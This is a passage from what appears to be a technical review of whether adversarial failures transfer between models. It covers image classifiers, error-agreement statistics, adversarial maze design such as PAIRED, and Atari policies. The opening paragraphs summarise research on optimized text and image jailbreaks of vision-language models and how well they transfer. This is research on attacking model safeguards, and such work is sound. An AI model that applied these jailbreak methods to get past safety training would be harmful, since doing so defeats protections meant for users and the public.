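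If this explanation is right, attacks through text should transfer, and they did. Gupta and colleagues optimized a piece of text against two vision-language models, then tried it without any image on 14 others. Success rates on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the new model used the same language model as one of the original two. The type of image network seemed to make little difference.

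They also got a form of image attack to transfer by skipping the connector. They took the connector's output for an image and searched for a change to it that would manipulate the language model alone. The result worked on other models too, which is good evidence that the image network and connector prevent transfer in these systems. The attack is not practical, however, because an attacker who can only submit pictures cannot set the connector's output.

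The difference from image classifiers may also come from the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes any of hundreds of wrong labels, whereas a jailbreak must produce a useful answer to a harmful request. That is closer to a targeted attack, and targeted attacks built using a single model rarely transferred between Liu and colleagues' classifiers either. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial images made the answers of models not used to build the attack more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, so attacks with easier goals may transfer more often.

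They also mention a later paper that claims to have transferred image jailbreaks between openly available models, and they stress that their own failures do not prove such attacks impossible. Both groups mainly tested systems that join an image network to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start, though they suspect that these also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer.

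## Do whole scenes that one classifier misreads also fool others?

Unusual scenes that fool one image classifier often fool others. A high transfer rate can mean little, though, because some sets of scenes are so hard that a second model would fail on almost all of them, whether or not they fooled the first. Models that fail on the same scene tend to give it different wrong labels. Copies of one model that differ only in their random seed can also have quite different error rates on unusual images.

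Most of the attacks described so far add a small change to an ordinary picture. A photograph of an overturned school bus, by contrast, has a correct label of its own, with no original image to compare it with and no perturbation budget. The same is true of an environment configuration in reinforcement learning, since a maze with an awkward layout is still a valid maze. Whole scenes are therefore the closest that image classification comes to testing whether environments that are hard for one policy are also hard for others.

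### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for poses that make a classifier fail. They bought three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and things found near streets, and used a renderer, a program that turns such models into flat pictures. They described each pose with six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. The object's shape and surface stayed the same, and the background was plain grey. When the objects appeared at ordinary angles and distances, Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the pictures correctly.

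Alcorn and colleagues drew poses at random, allowing any rotation and any position with the object's centre in view. They made a million pictures of each object under each of three lighting conditions. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly, with a range from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella. Starting from a pose that the classifier got right, they could typically find a failure by tilting the object about 8 degrees or moving it two pixels sideways.

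Random search was enough to find errors of any kind. To get a particular wrong label, Alcorn and colleagues needed a gradient, which standard renderers cannot supply, so they estimated it by moving each pose number wᵢ slightly up and down:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

L is the loss for the chosen label, and h was 0.001. Following this estimate produced the chosen label in 92% of trials for the median object-label pair, compared with 78% for random search. The chosen labels came from each object's 50 most common errors, so an arbitrary label would probably have been harder to reach.

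For each object, Alcorn and colleagues tested transfer on 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. Few attacks on pixels transfer this well. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of poses drawn at random, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 could have raised AlexNet's error rate by at most a third of a percentage point. Inception-v3 and AlexNet both fail on nearly every strange pose, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Inception-v3's failures predict AlexNet's.

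The two models also seldom gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3. AlexNet did so for 10.1% of the poses, and ResNet-50 for 27.7%.

The results for YOLOv3 are more informative. YOLOv3 is an object detector, which locates objects in a picture as well as naming them, and it learned from a different collection of photographs, MS COCO. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on the 13 objects it recognised well in ordinary poses. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, but on only 19% of those Inception-v3 confidently classified correctly.

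Neither group of poses gives YOLOv3's failure rate on random poses, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. On average, Inception-v3 misclassified about 89% of random poses of these 13 objects. If the confident answers are typical of the rest, YOLOv3 would fail on about 71% of random poses. Knowing that Inception-v3 failed on a pose would then raise YOLOv3's expected failure rate only to 75.5%, while knowing that Inception-v3 succeeded would lower it to 19%. So when a model fails on most scenes, its successes can be better evidence of how another model will perform than its failures are.

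Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail partly because photographers favour certain views. They compared some of the misclassified pictures with the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the same kind of object and found that the poses mostly differed. Balls, which look much the same from every side, were easier to classify. Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% to 5% of random poses of three footballs. But it misclassified nearly half the pictures of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "billiard ball" for the ping-pong ball.

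Training a classifier on objects in strange poses reduced its errors, but mainly on those same objects. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs plus 1,300 misclassified pictures of each object. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new objects of the same kinds, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The retrained network may have learned a few details of each training object, or used the grey background as a clue.

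Some of these failures may be unavoidable. Alcorn and colleagues consider it an ill-posed task to name an object in an arbitrary pose, and a random pose can bring the object so close to the camera that only part of it is visible. Their figures do not include how often people could name the objects in the same random pictures.

### Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies

Real photographs chosen by hand avoid that problem. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a test set called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that fooled ResNet-50. They chose 200 ImageNet categories that a classifier should not confuse, and downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites. They then ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than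 15% probability.

Each pair of confused categories could appear at most 15 times in a shortlist, to keep the errors varied. Graduate students then chose clear photographs that showed only one of the categories. Of 81,413 images downloaded for dragonflies, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 were included in ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs in all.

The table shows how accurately other models labelled them. Except where it says otherwise, the models learned from the standard ImageNet collection.

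| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many images | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified ResNet | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

The choice of photographs mattered a great deal. Ordinary classifiers usually mislabel at most 10% of standard ImageNet photographs in these 200 categories, but the newly trained ResNet-50 mislabeled about 98% of the chosen photographs. Part of that gap could come from the change of source, since photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr may be harder than ImageNet's. But the filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so most of the downloads were not hard for a ResNet-50.

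Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Most of the photographs therefore contain enough information to label them correctly, and the failures come mostly from the models. These failures were widespread, and AlexNet, from 2012, did as badly as networks several years newer.

DeiT-base, a 2020 model trained on the same ImageNet photographs, did much better, which suggests that many of the failures were specific to a generation of models and its training methods. DeiT's design was probably not the only cause, because its training also included heavy data augmentation. One such method, blending pairs of images, raised a ResNet-50's score from 2.17% to 6.6%. Adversarial training instead lowered the score to 1.68%, and training first on photographs of places lowered it to 1.56%.

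DeiT-base still misclassified more than 70% of the photographs. The scores are from 2020 and 2021, so we cannot tell from them how much of this shared weakness remains in newer models.

A model's score on ImageNet-A depends on both how accurate it is and how much its errors differ from ResNet-50's, so a higher score does not by itself show that a model is better at hard photographs. Suppose a new model and ResNet-50 each classify about 90% of ordinary photographs correctly, but their errors are unrelated. The new model would still be right on about 90% of the ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, despite being no more accurate overall. To separate the two factors, researchers could collect a new set of photographs that the new model misclassifies and test ResNet-50 on them. If ResNet-50 did well, the new model would have exchanged some old failures for new ones.

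### Measuring whether two models share errors

Researchers can also compare two models without choosing images that fool either. They give both models the same images and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This count can mislead, because two accurate models agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂, unrelated errors would produce agreement of

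c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and if the observed agreement is c_obs,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 when the models agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. It is negative when they tend to fail on different images. The table below gives invented results for two models on 1,000 images.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
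| Model A right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Model A wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 800 images, so c_obs is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. That gives κ = 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. Model B fails on 150 of the 200 images that fool model A, or 75%, compared with 30% of all images.

When two models have the same error rate b, and t is the share of one model's failures that the other also gets wrong, κ simplifies to (t − b) / (1 − b). An experimenter who knows the base rate can correct a transfer rate with the same formula. If two models each fail on 20% of images, a κ of 0.23 means that each fails on about 38% of the images that fool the other, and a κ of 0.79 means about 83%.

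*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used κ to compare sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with one another and with ten people. The images were line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did.

The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Networks from the same family agreed more on average, but those from different families also agreed strongly. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, modelled on the primate visual system. ResNet-50's average κ with people was only 0.068, while people averaged 0.331 with one another.

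The low agreement between networks and people is partly due to their difference in accuracy. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, their agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, because the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. On the pictures with conflicting cues, people chose the correct shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%. At those accuracies, κ could not be much above 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half of the possible maximum.

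*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ can therefore mean that a model has stopped making the errors another observer makes, rather than that it makes different ones.

A later study, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), questions the high agreement between networks. It found an average κ of 0.23 between networks, with a spread of 0.07, and 0.22 between two monkeys. The study suggests the larger values between networks come from biases in their decoders, the final step that turns activations into a choice of category.

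Networks with different activations can still make the same errors if their decoders favour the same categories. Geirhos and colleagues used one rule to convert every network's thousand class probabilities into sixteen broad categories, which could have added to such a shared bias. The higher figures can still help predict whether a second model will fail, since a shared bias in the last step causes real errors, but they are weaker evidence that the networks represent the images in the same way.

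The value of κ also depends on the images and the models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for models trained on very large web collections, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), people's average κ with one another was 0.489, compared with 0.331 in the 2020 experiment. A κ measured on silhouettes is therefore a poor guide to how often two models would share failures on, say, photographs taken at night.

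### Models that differ only in their random seed

Copies of a single network design don't always fail almost identically, even though networks of different designs share many errors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported this finding in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

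They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random choices made during the final training on ImageNet.

D'Amour and colleagues then ran two stress tests, which check how a model handles conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. ImageNet-C applies realistic damage, such as blur, to the ImageNet test photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest level of damage.

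| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50s varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Copies two standard deviations above and below the average would label 24.5% and 14.9% of the pixelated photographs correctly, respectively. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only weakly related to its accuracy on damaged ones. BiT was far more accurate on every stress test, but accuracy still varied between its copies, and on images with changed contrast it varied more than it did between the ResNet-50s.

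The ResNet-50s differed only slightly in accuracy on ObjectNet, but if the errors had fallen at random among them, a spread this large would have appeared only about 0.2% of the time. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

That 51% almost certainly includes photographs that both models got wrong but labeled differently. If two models each had 25.9% accuracy and their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on only about 38% of photographs.

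These findings are compatible with the ImageNet-A results. Even on pixelated photographs, where the seeds made the most difference, a typical ResNet-50 got more than three quarters wrong. If one copy fails on most images of some kind, another copy probably will too, though its error rate could differ by several points. ImageNet-A also contains only photographs on which two networks failed by a clear margin, so it leaves out many of the borderline cases where a change of seed is most likely to matter.

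D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures caused by underspecification from those caused by misleading patterns in the training data. For example, surgeons often mark suspicious skin with ink before photographing it, and an earlier study found that a skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink. The marks are useful for classifying such photographs, so an accurate model trained on them should still fail on unmarked skin when retrained with a new random seed. In underspecification, the data support several equally accurate rules and the seed can determine which one a model learns, so a copy trained with a different seed may not have the same fault.

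They found signs of the second kind of failure in ten classifiers that detect a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The classifiers differed only in the random starting values for the final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers were nearly identical in how closely their stated confidence matched their actual accuracy on the four familiar camera types, but they clearly differed on the new one.

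Missing training data can still lead models to fail on the same images, however. Photographs seldom show buses upside down, so many different rules for classifying such poses would fit ImageNet's training photographs equally well. Yet AlexNet and Inception-v3 both failed on nearly all the strange poses, and differed mainly in the wrong labels they gave.

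## How does an adversarial environment differ from an adversarial image?

An adversarial environment is a whole task rather than a slightly altered picture, which makes transfer harder to measure. If the task is impossible, every policy fails and transfer looks perfect. A policy can also fail through bad luck, in which case a second policy may succeed at the same task and transfer looks absent. An experimenter has to rule out impossible tasks and unlucky failures before comparing two policies.

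### Failure sets and their overlap

Let J(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in configuration θ, which is its average return over many episodes. (In the earlier formulas for images, J was the loss and θ the weights.) If S is the set of solvable configurations and c is the lowest expected return that counts as success, the failure set of π is

F(π) = { θ in S : J(π, θ) < c }

The transfer rate from policy A to policy B is the chance that a configuration from A's failure set also lies in B's:

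P( θ in F(B) | θ in F(A) )

The base rate is P(θ in F(B)), the same probability for a configuration drawn from all of S. Both probabilities depend on how the experimenter samples configurations, so the sampling method must be the same for both.

Suppose policy A fails in 5% of solvable mazes, policy B fails in 20%, and both fail in 4%. The transfer rate from A to B is 80%, compared with B's base rate of 20%. The transfer rate from B to A is 20%, compared with A's base rate of 5%. The two transfer rates differ because the failure sets differ in size, but each is four times its base rate.

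Transfer can also fall below the base rate. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a small game with five configurations. Five policies each score 100 in four configurations and 0 in a fifth, which differs for each policy. If the configurations are equally likely, each policy has a base rate of failure of 20%, but the transfer rate between any two is zero. All five average 80, so their averages don't show that they fail in different configurations. A sixth policy scores 75 in every configuration, which counts as success, so it never fails despite its lower average.

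A threshold c on return may not separate good policies from bad ones when the best possible return varies between mazes. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues use, an agent that reaches the goal at step M gets 1 − 0.9M/L, where L is the step limit, and an agent that never reaches it gets 0. With a limit of 250, a policy that always takes the shortest route through a 70-step maze gets about 0.75, and so, on average, does a policy that fails 22% of the time in a ten-step maze and otherwise takes the shortest route. An experimenter can separate the two by setting the threshold on the success rate, or on how far the return falls below the best possible.

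### What changes when the attacker builds a maze

A small perturbation does not change an image's correct label, so researchers seldom check each altered image. In a maze, however, one extra block can make the goal unreachable. Dennis and colleagues used an adversary network to place the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a maze's 169 free tiles. They also tried an adversary that went through the tiles in order and chose what to put on each. The mazes solved in that version had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version they kept. They suspect that before training, this adversary built mostly impossible mazes, from which nothing could be learned.

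Attackers also have no gradient of the return to follow. Alcorn and colleagues could change the angle of a school bus slightly and measure the effect, but a block in a maze is either present or absent. Attackers therefore have to try configurations and keep the ones that score well. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, generate mazes at random and keep the best. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, start from mazes that already score well, add or remove a few blocks or move the goal, and keep the results that also score well.

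Editing works best if similar mazes have similar scores. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give an example where they do not, using mazes that contain a locked door and a key. The agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall as long as there is another route to the goal. Adding a single block can close that route, which makes the maze much harder because the agent must first find the key.

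The search method also affects what a transfer rate means. If an experimenter draws mazes at random and keeps every one that defeats policy A, policy B's failure rate on those mazes estimates the transfer rate directly. A trained adversary may instead produce many variants of one maze, and Mead and colleagues note that it is hard to keep such an adversary's mazes diverse. Because these variants mostly repeat the same failure, they are a poor guide to the rest of A's failure set.

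A further difference is that a classifier gives one answer, while a policy makes many decisions in a row. If it has a chance q of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of failing within n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1%, the policy fails about 10% of the time over 10 steps and 63% over 100. A policy with q = 0.5% fails about 5% and 39% of the time. Both fail more often in long mazes, so failures in long mazes will seem to transfer between them even if their mistakes are unrelated. The base rate should therefore come from mazes of similar length. The formula also treats every step as equally risky, but one wrong turn can take a policy somewhere it rarely went in training, where another mistake is more likely.

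Finally, a classifier receives every pixel, but an agent may encounter only part of its environment. In a maze that forks near the start, with a long dead end on the left, policy A might go left and run out of time while policy B goes right and reaches the goal. The failure does not transfer, but B might have done no better in the dead end. To find out, the experimenter could start B inside it or test B on a mirror image of the maze. Jiang and colleagues found a similar habit in one of their agents, which solved mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall.

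Mead and colleagues generate each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, since parts the agent never observes cannot affect its score. A maze built this way around policy A has gaps wherever A did not look. Someone would have to fill those gaps before testing policy B, and how they did so could affect B's result.

### Checking that a task is solvable

For a small maze, a computer can check every route from start to goal. Other tasks need a more general method. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built a tool called AIProbe, which compares an agent with a planner, a separate program that searches for a solution. It works in three steps:

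1. AIProbe generates varied configurations and tasks. It divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so that the tests cover the whole range.
2. The planner looks for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal in a simulator. It can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's policy or its model of the world.
3. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe blames the environment.

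The planner estimates how many actions separate the current state from the goal, tries random sequences of that length, and backs up when a sequence leads to a bad state, such as a crash. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, to confirm that none exists.

The check matters most in a task called Lava, where an agent crosses a grid without stepping on deadly tiles. On average, 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks had no solution. The standard agent failed all of these and none of the others. Without the planner, its failure rate would seem to be 68%. A second agent that also solved every solvable task would fail on the same tasks, for a transfer rate of 100%. Neither agent has any failures once the planner excludes the unsolvable tasks.

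Mehta and colleagues also tested three faulty versions of the Lava agent. One had no information about the lava's location, one got no penalty for entering it, and one had both faults. Each failed an average of 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks. The identical averages suggest that all three failed on the same tasks, as we would expect if each planned its route as though the lava were harmless.

Searching for hard tasks can turn up more impossible ones. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, for 10,000 Lava tasks on which the agent would probably fail, the standard agent failed 8,793. Since it had failed no solvable task in the first test, most of the tasks it failed here were probably impossible too.

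Finding a working plan proves that a task is solvable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is unsolvable unless the search was exhaustive. In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. Discarding those tasks may remove many of the hardest solvable ones. AIProbe also requires an action to have the same effect every time. The physics engine for a simulated walking robot introduces small random differences, so Mehta and colleagues could not separate agent errors from impossible tasks for that robot.

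A plan may also depend on information the agent lacks. The planner can enter a corridor, hit lava and back up, but the agent gets only one attempt. Suppose two corridors look identical from outside and only one, chosen at random for each maze, is safe. Every maze has a solution, but no policy can succeed more than half the time on average. Two policies could then fail in the same mazes without having a flaw in common. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes this limit in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, some of which may be impossible to remove when an agent sees only part of its environment or when chance plays a role.

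Mead and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation: they treat a maze as unsolvable if the policy has never solved it. This is reasonable in training, where an agent learns little from a maze it never solves. But the rule also discards any solvable maze that the policy always fails to solve, which is the clearest failure an experimenter could find.

### Failures selected from noise

A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. A policy often picks its actions partly at random, and the environment may be random too, so the policy's results over a few episodes in a maze can be far from its average there.

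Suppose a policy fails 10% of episodes in each of 10,000 mazes, and an experimenter runs four episodes per maze. The chance that it fails all four in a given maze is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so this will happen in about one maze. If the experimenter tests the policy in that maze again, it will fail 10% of the time, as in every other maze.

If the experimenter skips this retest and tries a second policy, which also fails 10% of the time, the failure rate will seem to fall from 100% to 10%. This drop looks like a failure that does not transfer, but the first policy had no special weakness in the maze for the second to share.

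Noise can also hide real transfer. Suppose ten of the 10,000 mazes are hard for the policy, which fails 90% of episodes in those and 10% in the rest. The experimenter runs two episodes in each maze and keeps the mazes where the policy fails both times. That selects about 8 of the hard mazes and about 100 of the others. If the second policy is an exact copy of the first, it will fail in only about 16% of episodes across the selected mazes, so the two policies will appear to share few failures even though they are identical.

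The experimenter can solve this by running 20 fresh episodes of the source policy in each of the 108 selected mazes and keeping the mazes where it fails at least ten times. This would keep nearly all the hard mazes and almost no ordinary ones, and the copy would then fail about 90% of the time. The retest adds about 2,200 episodes to the original 20,000. The experimenter should calculate the source policy's failure rate from the fresh episodes only, because the mazes were selected for having failures in the earlier ones.

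### Regret and PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues developed adversarial environments to train better policies, not to study transfer. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), is designed to produce tasks that are difficult but possible. It trains three networks: a protagonist, the policy they want to improve; an antagonist, a second policy for the same task; and an adversary, which builds the environments.

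The adversary's aim is to maximise the protagonist's regret. For a policy π in configuration θ, this is

R(π, θ) = J(π*, θ) − J(π, θ)

where π* is the best policy for that configuration. Researchers seldom know the best policy, so PAIRED uses the antagonist in its place:

R ≈ J(antagonist, θ) − J(protagonist, θ)

In each round, the adversary builds a maze and both policies attempt it several times. Training then adjusts the adversary to widen the gap between their returns, while both policies learn to solve the maze. Neither policy earns any return in an impossible maze, so the gap is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building one.

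Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes without training them further. PAIRED's protagonists solved one difficult maze in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Policies trained against an adversary that only minimised their return solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of attempts, and policies trained on random mazes solved neither.

They also prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret will solve every solvable configuration under two conditions. A single policy must be able to solve them all, and the returns for success must differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Their maze rewards do not meet the second condition, because successes range from 0.1 to almost 1 while failures score 0. With a limit of 250 steps, taking 220 steps when ten would do gives a regret of about 0.76, slightly more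 than failing in a 70-step maze. High regret can therefore mean a slow success, so an experimenter looking for failures should check whether the agent reached the goal.

PAIRED also tends to favour easy mazes. An antagonist scores 0.96 in a maze where it reaches the goal in 10 steps, and 0.75 in one where it takes 70. If the protagonist fails in both, the first maze produces the larger gap. This helps with training, because the protagonist gets the easiest mazes it cannot yet solve. But those are also the mazes it fails that other competent policies are most likely to solve.

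In a car-racing task, Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary built tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and that training on them taught the protagonist to drive in ways that failed even on simple tracks. The adversary's tracks also became less complex as training went on. A failure on one of these tracks may come from a quirk of one protagonist's training, so there is little reason to expect a separately trained policy to share it.

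PAIRED's mazes are thus a biased sample for measuring transfer. If the adversary succeeds, the antagonist will solve most of the mazes that the protagonist fails, so testing the antagonist would give a low transfer rate by design. A fairer test would use a third policy that had no part in choosing the mazes. The experimenter would also need to save a copy of the protagonist when it fails, because further training may teach it to solve the maze.

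A failure can also produce no gap between the two policies. Suppose neither the protagonist nor the antagonist has learned to use the key in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Both fail whenever they need it, so the gap is zero, as it would be in an impossible maze. But the true regret is large, because another policy could fetch the key and reach the goal. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes a related problem, which is that the adversary cannot continue to train the protagonist once the antagonist stops improving.

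In practice, PAIRED can detect some weaknesses that the two policies share, because it subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. Suppose solving a maze earns a return of 1 and failing earns 0, each policy succeeds half the time, and the antagonist gets four attempts. The antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the expected difference is 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44, even though the policies are equally good.

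### Minimising the return instead

A purely minimising adversary searches for the configuration where J(π, θ) is lowest. It ignores how other policies perform, so it has no bias against shared failures, but it favours impossible tasks. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, this kind of adversary put the goal out of reach. In another experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once those forces could match the robot's own strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. *No Regrets* (2024) notes that methods for training against worst-case conditions tend to prioritise unsolvable tasks.

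Some researchers limit the adversary by hand. According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, POET, an earlier system that builds terrain for a walking robot, keeps only terrain where the robot's return is between 50 and 300. The lower limit removes impossible terrain, but it also removes terrain that is too hard for this robot but that another could cross.

The table compares five ways to score a maze, assuming a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate; *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* discusses it as an alternative to regret. The PAIRED row assumes four attempts by the antagonist. In the third column, a perfect policy would always succeed.

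| Score | Solvable, but both policies always fail | Only the protagonist fails | Both succeed half the time | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising: 1 − protagonist's average return | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap between the two average returns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIRED: antagonist's best − protagonist's average | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Learnability for the protagonist | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| True regret | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

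True regret is the only score that is high for a solvable maze that neither policy solves and zero for an impossible one. An experimenter with a planner can approximate it by keeping only the mazes the planner solves and then minimising the protagonist's return. The planner replaces the antagonist as the evidence that a maze can be solved. Unlike the antagonist, it does not learn from the same mazes as the protagonist, so it is less likely to fail on the same ones.

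Another way to search for shared failures is to test a group of policies. Dennis and colleagues tried a version of PAIRED that scores each maze by the group's best return minus its average return. With five policies, and a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a maze scores 0.2 if one policy fails, 0.8 if four fail and 0 if all five fail. The highest score therefore goes to a maze where all but one policy fail, and the one success proves that the maze is solvable.

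This version did worse than the original PAIRED at training, but its scoring rule is better suited to finding shared failures. Each policy attempted each maze only once, so confirming those failures would require new episodes. The search would also miss any solvable maze that every policy in the group fails.

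## Do altered observations that fool one policy fool others?

Altered observations made to fool one policy usually lower the returns of other policies for the same task, though by less than they lower the source policy's return. The evidence is weaker than for image classifiers, because most studies test only a few policies and some don't compare the altered observations with random noise. Many newer robot policies start from pretrained models, so a weakness they share may come from those models.

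### Separately trained Atari policies

Huang and colleagues tested transfer in four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), using policies trained with three algorithms. Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjust the probability of each action directly. All the policies used the same network design, which takes the last four screens as 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images.

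For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, left only one policy, so they couldn't test transfer to another policy trained with the same algorithm. Each result is an average return over ten episodes.

The attacker altered the observations with the gradient sign step or with variants that limit either the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the sum of its absolute changes. When the attacker knew the target policy's weights, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale often cut the return by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered screen in that format would erase it.

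Huang and colleagues found that perturbations did less damage when computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm than when computed on the target policy itself, and still less when computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even across algorithms, the attack significantly reduced the return in most games, especially with a larger ε. This transfer suggests that the policies had a good deal in common, although each had gathered its own experience.

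It is hard to tell how much the policies' weaknesses had in common. Huang and colleagues plotted return against perturbation size ε but gave no transfer rates. They also did not test random noise or measure how closely the policies' gradients aligned, so some of the drop in return could reflect the target policy's general fragility rather than a shared weakness.

Attacks that limited the sum of the changes transferred unusually well. For most games and algorithms, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed on the target policy. This limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot. The input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values, so at ε = 0.001 the changes can add up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a false ball below the real one. A false ball could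 mislead any policy that follows the ball, and perhaps a person too, so high transfer here need not mean that the policies share a hidden flaw.

Later work also found transfer between algorithms. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes experiments by Fan and colleagues with A2C, a close relative of A3C. Attacks made on A2C policies also markedly cut the returns of policies trained with other algorithms, though they had to perturb the observations more often to do so.

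### Learning from the same experience

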